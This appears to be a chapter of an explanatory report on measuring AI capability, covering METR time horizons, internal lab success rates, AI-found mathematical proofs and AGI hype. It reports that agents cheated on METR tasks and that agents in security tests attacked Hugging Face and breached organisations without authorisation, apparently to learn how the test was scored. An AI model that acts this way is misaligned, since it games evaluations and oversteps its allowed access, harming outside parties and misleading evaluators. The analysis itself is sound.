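*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure of task length, attributes much of the progress in software to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Mistakes are easier to notice in software than in work such as jewellery design, because a faulty program often produces an error message.

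The Center for AI Safety learned how much this matters when it tried to replace RLI's human evaluators with an automated judge, an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, the same share that the human evaluators had accepted. They then gave it work from two newer models.

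| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

A company that relied on this judge would have accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects instead of 15. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help track relative progress. But a threshold that works when most submissions are obviously bad can fail when they look better but still aren't good enough.

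One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how this can happen. A client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Anyone who opened the model in the right program would have seen the problem. Agents are still bad at operating such programs, so an AI judge tends to miss the same flaws as the AI worker.

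The researchers also found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that results improved when a separate critic agent sent it back for revision. This makes the system more independent because no person has to take part, but the critic can only send work back for faults it notices.

### Measuring longer tasks

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A horizon of 12 hours means that the system can do work that would take a person 12 hours. The system itself may finish much sooner. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method, which works roughly as follows:

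1. People with relevant expertise carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve passes through 50%.

One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

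where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, the two figures that Huxiu reported. Then h is 12 hours and b is about 0.6, which gives these predictions:

| Time a person needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
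| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The system would fail one in 20 tasks that take a person five minutes, but finish a third of those that take a full working week. The 70-minute figure is therefore much more relevant than the 12-hour one to someone who needs reliable work.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's 50% time horizons for successive models: four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The rise from four minutes to 12 hours is about 7.5 doublings, which puts the doubling time since GPT-4 at less than five months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven.

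This is impressive growth, but the latest values are very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and takes the trend seriously, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. She gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which would be over a year of progress if the horizon doubled every four months. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, because METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure anything longer.

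Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to estimate. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider them robust. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly three times, cheating four times and failing three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the tester ignores those runs. With enough tasks like this, the choice of scoring could shift the estimated horizon by many hours.

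Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models covered most of this easy range between GPT-4 and o1, which probably made progress in those years look faster than it was. This can't explain the growth since o1, because difficulty does rise steadily with length among longer tasks.

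*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

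### Task length outside software

The argument from trends in task length depends on longer jobs being harder for AI. METR found this to be true of software tasks, but in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as jobs took professionals longer.

If a system's success rate is about the same for jobs of every length, the rate never crosses 50%, so the system has no time horizon in METR's sense that could double. A doubling time for software tasks therefore cannot predict when AI will be able to edit films or design buildings. The kind of job seems to matter more than its length. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

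Even Fable 5 completed only about 38 projects, so a moderate effect of project length could easily have failed to appear by chance. An effect within one kind of work, such as animation, might also disappear when the results for animation and music are combined. The professionals also estimated their own hours, although Brand and Burnham note that these estimates fit what the professionals were paid.

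Progress outside software is not necessarily slow. RLI's top score has risen quickly, and the Center for AI Safety says the pattern may change as models improve. But a forecast for freelance work should be based on the automation rate itself, for which there are only nine months of data.

METR's original tasks all involved software or research, so in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), its researchers looked for similar trends in other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer. They warned that the data for many of these areas were less robust.

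### Figures from inside the laboratories

AI companies can measure success on work that their own staff need done, which is less artificial than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
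|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported in September that people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs help halfway through can still save a researcher a lot of time, but only as an assistant, because somebody has to be there to notice when it needs help.

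Success also depends on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. OpenAI was measuring its own products, but it had little reason to exaggerate how much its staff still have to do.

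These figures can be compared with METR's. If each range is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, METR's curve fits both points exactly and gives the following horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A fit to two points is crude, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, which is not far from the pace METR finds in software, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. On these numbers, agents are getting much better at sometimes finishing difficult tasks, but only slightly better at reliably finishing easier ones.

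The writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible assignments, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's results to the newest models gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks with generally skilled people, and Naam says a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the extrapolated horizons three or four times as long, presumably because real work is messier than benchmark tasks.

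In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes further and argues that METR's tasks reveal almost nothing about the future of work. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks are unrealistic: a program can score them, they involve no other agents, resources are seldom limited and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. These are good reasons to distrust the graph's absolute values. But OpenAI's figures, which come from real assignments, also show lower success rates on longer tasks and rising success rates over time. METR's graph seems to show the direction of progress within AI research correctly, even if it makes agents look much more capable than they are.

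### Persisting for days

A long time horizon does not show that an agent can run for a long time, because the horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and an agent may finish a 12-hour job in one hour. Most tests end too quickly to measure persistence. If the runtimes listed for Agents' Last Exam are totals for all 122 tasks, every leading system averaged less than an hour and a half per task.

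Companies have described much longer runs. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls that in late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and had built an entire workplace chat application. This was a company's account of one success, and the number of failed attempts would be just as informative. The AI-managed shop in San Francisco ran for four months, but at a loss. Agents can evidently keep working for days or months if the harness keeps prompting them, so the quality of their decisions by the end of a run matters more than how long it lasts.

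### Choosing what to work on

The available tests of the top step ask a system to choose problems within a broad assignment, not to choose its own ultimate goals.

METR's November update included open-ended tasks. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result would be easier to interpret if the same researchers had also scored proposals from new graduates without knowing who wrote them, because most people's research ideas are not useful either. Still, it suggests that these models can't yet set METR's research agenda.

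In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a more complete research project. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 investigated questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

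The agents in this study could write the code and run the experiments, so they had largely mastered the lowest step of the ladder. They failed at deciding what would count as a convincing answer. The study covers only two papers, and authors may judge a rival attempt at their own question harshly, though they also know best where such a project can go wrong. The study used models from before Astra, so newer agents might do better.

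Anthropic's research seems to follow the same division of labour. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Yet staff told METR that research still advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that this might soon change.

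The published report lacks most of the evidence METR considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it. The measure also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate overall progress. If the finding is right, though, AI can speed up research considerably while people still choose most of the questions. Rapid progress at an AI company is therefore poor evidence that its systems work independently.

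### The 2026 incidents and the claim that models lack agency

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to a METR investigation published in August. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during tests. The incidents are evidence that agents can persist and coordinate, and also that they can judge the limits of an assignment very poorly.

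Hundreds of AI agents coordinated their actions towards a result over several days. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that language models lack persistent goals, at least if that means that a model cannot keep pursuing an aim over many steps. Shalizi, who denies that models have goals even in the way a thermostat does, could reply that the agents were only producing the kind of text that follows a description of an agent. But their coordination justifies speaking of a goal at least as well as a thermostat's behaviour does.

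The agents in these incidents seem to have adopted an intermediate goal that nobody had given them, in order to achieve a goal that people had set. METR thought that the main aim of the attack was probably to learn how the test was scored, which makes sense only because people had set the test. The incidents therefore don't show that the agents chose their own ultimate goals. But critics of Chen and colleagues sometimes treat the ability to form intermediate goals as what current systems lack for general intelligence, so these incidents count in the systems' favour, even though the behaviour was unwelcome. A few incidents can't show how reliably agents do this, since the public rarely hears about runs in which agents stayed within their instructions or gave up.

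How much the agents' poor judgement counts against them depends on its cause. They may not have understood that outside systems were off limits, which most human employees would have known without being told. That would be a gap in competence, much like those on METR's judgement tasks. Or they may have understood the limits and ignored them, which would be a failure of alignment and would cast little doubt on their intelligence.

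## Have systems gone beyond what people supplied?

People had set the overall goal in all of these cases, but a system working towards someone else's goal can still find something that nobody knew. Farrell and colleagues doubt that large models can, because they see the models as a way of passing on what people have already worked out. One way to test this on a particular result is to ask which human input, if removed, would have prevented it. Five inputs are worth separating:

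- the problem, which someone has to pose
- the background knowledge, meaning the facts and methods available at the start
- the search, in which someone tries ideas and drops the ones that fail
- the checking, which establishes that the answer is right
- the choice of what matters, which decides where the effort goes and which answers deserve attention

This removal test is too harsh if applied strictly, because human discoveries also depend on inherited knowledge. A fairer version compares the system with people who had the same inputs. If experts had the problem and the literature for decades and did not find the answer, the system's search added something they had not supplied.

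### AlphaZero

David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaZero in *Science* in 2018. Its predecessor AlphaGo had begun by imitating expert games of Go, but AlphaZero received only the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and played against itself, at first almost at random. Before each move, it searched possible continuations and found a better move than its neural network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made later searches stronger. After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

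AlphaZero learned chess without using any human games, though people still supplied the rules, the definition of winning and the learning method. Later work suggests that it found ideas that strong players lacked. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted some of its concepts and showed examples to four grandmasters, who all became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions.

Chess gives a program two things that research usually does not: a complete list of legal moves and an undisputed result.

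### How checked answers can take a model past imitation

Language models start from human text, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives them something like chess's undisputed result. A widely used version, which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, works roughly as follows:

1. The training program picks a problem with a checkable answer.
2. The model writes several attempts, say eight. They differ because the program samples each token at random from the model's probabilities.
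3. A checker gives each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two are right.
4. The program subtracts the group's average, 0.25, so right attempts score +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.
6. It repeats this with many thousands of problems.

Nobody has to show the model a solution, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but it is easy to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

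The method goes beyond imitation by rewarding rare successes until they become common. Suppose a proof takes five steps and the model has a 20% chance of getting each one right. It will finish about one attempt in 3,000. If practice on shorter problems raises the chance per step to 60%, it will finish about one in 13, which gives the checker plenty of successes to reward. But if all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

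### New ability or better odds?

That limit is behind a dispute over whether this training adds ability or only makes answers likelier that the model could already produce. Researchers study it with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training it solves A on 90% of attempts and B never. The average pass@k over the two problems is:

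| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on one attempt, but only half as many problems are within its reach.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. Most of the trained models' solutions were ones the originals were already reasonably likely to produce. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training sharpened existing abilities without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, widened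 the range of problems a model could solve.

Later papers dispute this on several grounds, one being that some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead even at large k. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection by checking a small sample by hand, and had found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems in it.

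Another is that the training was too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for much longer, on 136,000 problems of several kinds. It solved some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some tasks that the original already did well, the range of problems the model could solve did shrink.

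In a more controlled experiment, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented text operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to combine operations it had not seen together and to handle longer chains. Supervised training on the same kind of problem did not have this effect.

The dispute cannot be settled without a limit on k, the number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so the original model would eventually write any proof. If its chance were one in a billion, it would need about 700 million attempts for an even chance of success. If training raised that chance to one in ten, anyone limited to a realistic number of attempts would call it a new ability. Yue and colleagues' finding is good evidence about fairly short training of open models, but it does not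 establish a limit for the much larger training runs behind a system like Astra.

### The era of experience

Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think human data will matter less and less. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitation can reproduce human competence but cannot go far beyond it, and that companies have used most of the best human data in fields such as mathematics and code. In their view, a system needs data that improve as it does, which it can get by acting and observing what happens. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

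They also want rewards to depend on the consequences of a system's actions. Someone who rates a cake recipe by reading it can only reward what people already believe about cakes, but someone who eats the cake provides new information. Similarly, they argue, a system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained motion by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago by Newton's laws. People needed experiments to get from the first explanation to the second.

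The argument is persuasive about where new knowledge comes from, but less so about how quickly machines can get it. A proof checker can test results quickly and repeatedly, while a drug trial takes years, which helps explain why the strongest results of 2026 are in mathematics.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, some famous and many obscure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. It had instead found solutions in published papers that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main list of the problems, did not know about, and it would have had no result without those papers.

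In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set up a test that rules this out. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The model works without human guidance or internet access, but it has a stored copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

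With one attempt and $300 per conjecture, Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
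| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. That total includes 172 failed attempts at 56 other conjectures, a cost that companies leave out when they announce only their successes.

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number in a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it need not be, because for any fraction, however small, there are sets with large enough n whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

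Here people supplied the problems, the literature, the formal statements and the judgement that these 68 problems mattered. Astra did the search, and software checked the proofs. The same problems and nearly all the same papers had been available to mathematicians for decades, so on the fairer version of the removal test Astra went beyond what people had supplied, but only for a small share of the problems. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from a release by OpenAI that month.

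### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can break down if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case that Clay's statement of the problem allows.

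About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours, and Astra spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean. But OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes close human involvement. Staff began after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

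The background knowledge was even more important. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing an unusual strategy of stacking infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their version needed a force that was not smooth. OpenAI's system seems to have supplied the missing step, as did Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who used several AI models on closely related equations. Without the earlier strategy, a proof in four days would have been very unlikely.

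Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge kept in Codex. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. No outside body seems to have confirmed that finding, so this part of the removal test is unresolved.

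The result itself looks sound. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", though its review will take years. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code and the written paper contain different arguments. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a breakdown without outside force, but they had not yet released a data file that others need to check the claim.

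In its next release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, after trying the model on thousands of questions. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) and later reports. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI published about half the results without full verification.

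A correct result is also not always worth having. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, that he considered seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof. Mathematicians who had not asked for the work had to sort through what the model found.

### The Riemann hypothesis

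On 20 November, Alpöge announced a more famous result he had worked on with Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits he has not yet mastered parts of the argument.

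The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read in full. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after several independent programs had accepted it. Number theorists had already vetted the formal statement, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. These checks were needed because a proof checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

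Both contributions may have been necessary. Alpöge apparently could not complete the proof without Claude, and nobody has shown that Claude would have found the approach without him.

### The enzyme claim

Credit is harder to divide outside mathematics. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen objected, telling The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

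Suppose that is true. If the findings reached the model that made the discovery, whether in a prompt or through training data, the model might not have made the discovery without them. If they did not, two groups found the same thing independently, which happens often in science. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the full record of Claude's work and the dates and sources of any related data. A better test would be to run the same task on a model trained before the group shared anything. Until then, the enzyme is weak evidence either way, and at most it supports the word "helped".

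### Whether recombination counts

Some evidence supports the common objection that AI results like these only recombine known techniques. Scientific American reports that experts found other mathematicians' recent ideas, not properly cited, in two of the most exciting of ten results that OpenAI published in August. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of another Millennium problem, that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, is logically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* traces the proof's methods to Tadeusz Balaban's work in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told the paper that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s", which suggests that the AI mainly supplied labour.

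The usual reply is that much human research also recombines known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom say this of open problems in general, and add that a small change to existing methods, which everyone had missed, may solve a famous one. Astra's proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, shows how little we may learn about a proof's originality from the techniques it uses. The conjecture says that a network of n points with enough links must contain every branching pattern, or tree, on k points.

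If there are m links, the proof looks at every possible ordering of the points and counts the later points linked to the first one. Over all orderings, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. If the network lacks some tree on k points, a second argument shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Comparing the two gives

m ≤ (k − 2)n ÷ 2

so any network with more links than that must contain the tree. Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard method that students learn early. Yet specialists had worked on the conjecture for more than 60 years without finding this use of it.

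The systems did work from old ingredients, but so do most mathematicians. A stronger objection is that the systems do not introduce ideas on which others can build. Quanta Magazine describes one AI solution that applied a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully used on the problem, and says that related techniques solved other important problems within days. This is an example of an idea others can build on, but one case does not show that such ideas are common. Bloom warns that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one, and they have only begun to study most of these proofs.

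The systems have shown much less ability to find good questions. People posed nearly all the problems described here, and as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, Erdős was as celebrated for his questions as for his theorems. In a partial exception, a member of Anthropic's staff set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026. The model failed but proved a different result about the same function, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct". Noticing something useful in a failed attempt is part of choosing what matters, but a person had still chosen the subject.

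### How much a child and a model have to learn from

Human text remains the largest input, and models need far more of it than people do. Alex Warstadt, Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2023) estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model also learned law, chemistry and dozens of languages from those trillions of words, which no 13-year-old knows. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues ran a contest to train models on at most 100 million words, and the best entries came close to models trained on far more text in tests of grammar. Learning to form sentences therefore seems to need much less text than companies use, although these small models could do little of what a chatbot does.

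Children also learn from sight, touch and conversation. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through their eyes as a large model gets from text. But blind children learn language well, so the volume of visual data cannot be the main explanation. Evolution gives children a head start too, though the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store a library. Most of the gap between children and models probably comes from children having a better way of learning.

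Chollet's measure divides by experience, so this counts heavily against the models. In practice it matters most in fields with little text and no automatic checker. Where a checker exists, a system can generate its own practice, as AlphaProof did, so the supply of human writing limits it less.

Pretrained models can also learn some new things from very little material. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. As with any in-context learning, the material had to be in the prompt each time.

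## Who gains from AGI claims, and how past predictions fared

OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of the discoveries just described, and they sell the systems that made them. Some critics think this commercial interest matters more than any single result. They treat AGI as a story that helps people raise money and win political support, and they look at who benefits when others believe it.

### AGI as a promise

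In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender describe AGI as a vague label for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that this vagueness benefits executives, who can attract billions in private and public money by promising AGI and are hard to hold to account because they never specified what they would deliver. They also say that definitions of AGI tend to suit the finances of the people who wrote them.

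Hanna and Bender also argue that AGI hype affects politics, by leading officials to believe that a program good at predicting words can do quite different work. The governor of California, for example, has suggested that AI could help solve traffic problems and homelessness. And if officials expect AGI to fix everything eventually, other research and public services begin to look like distractions. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025 but the Senate then removed by 99 votes to 1.

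The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about data centres' energy use because he thinks people are bad at cooperating on climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it. Anyone could use this argument to excuse almost any harm. The institute complains that people who promoted earlier technical fixes at least had to show how they would work. Pointing out the flaws of current models does little to counter the argument, because enthusiasts can reply that AGI will be a different kind of system.

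This is a good objection to Schmidt's reasoning, but it has little bearing on whether AGI is close. Even someone who expects AGI in five years has to weigh the emissions against the benefits and consider what happens if AGI takes thirty.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why the promise of AGI lasts so long. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product, persuades investors that they must act quickly, and often fades when the product disappoints. *Deep hype* is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time, so almost nobody can check it now. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep it going. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it will be used for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human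 survival and ethics.

A goal as vague as AGI appeals to many people at once, since a drug investor and a general can each imagine the machine they want. A company that promises AGI can change its product and go on making the same promise, whereas one that promises a new kind of insulin is in trouble if the insulin fails. A distant goal also delays disappointment. Visible successes such as ChatGPT make AGI more believable, and the huge investments that follow attract further attention.

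This is a plausible account of why missed deadlines have done so little to reduce enthusiasm for AGI. It fits less well with the evidence Belsunces Gonçalves presents, because several of the leaders he quotes gave dates that anyone can check. Brockman and Huang have since said that AGI is already here, rather than keeping it out of reach. He also assumes from the start that AGI is not technically feasible. A feasible technology that was still some way off could show all nine uncertainties, so we can't tell from them whether the promise is empty. In one example, he places an open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, but it came out nearly two months before.

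### When AGI was a contract term

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft would have no rights to such a system. Fortune (2024) observed that reaching AGI would greatly benefit OpenAI.

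The contract needed a test for AGI, but OpenAI's charter did not supply a workable one. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks how anyone could tell that a system outperforms people at valuable work before companies have used it, and says legal or ethical concerns might delay that use.

A later agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, from 2023, reportedly defined AGI by profit. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. A narrow but very profitable product could pass this test, while a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away might fail, because the test doesn't measure intelligence.

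The profit test protected Microsoft, whose rights would last until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). But Fortune (2025) says that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the companies did not publish the 2023 agreement.

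In October 2025 the companies changed the terms. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would also have lost some exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

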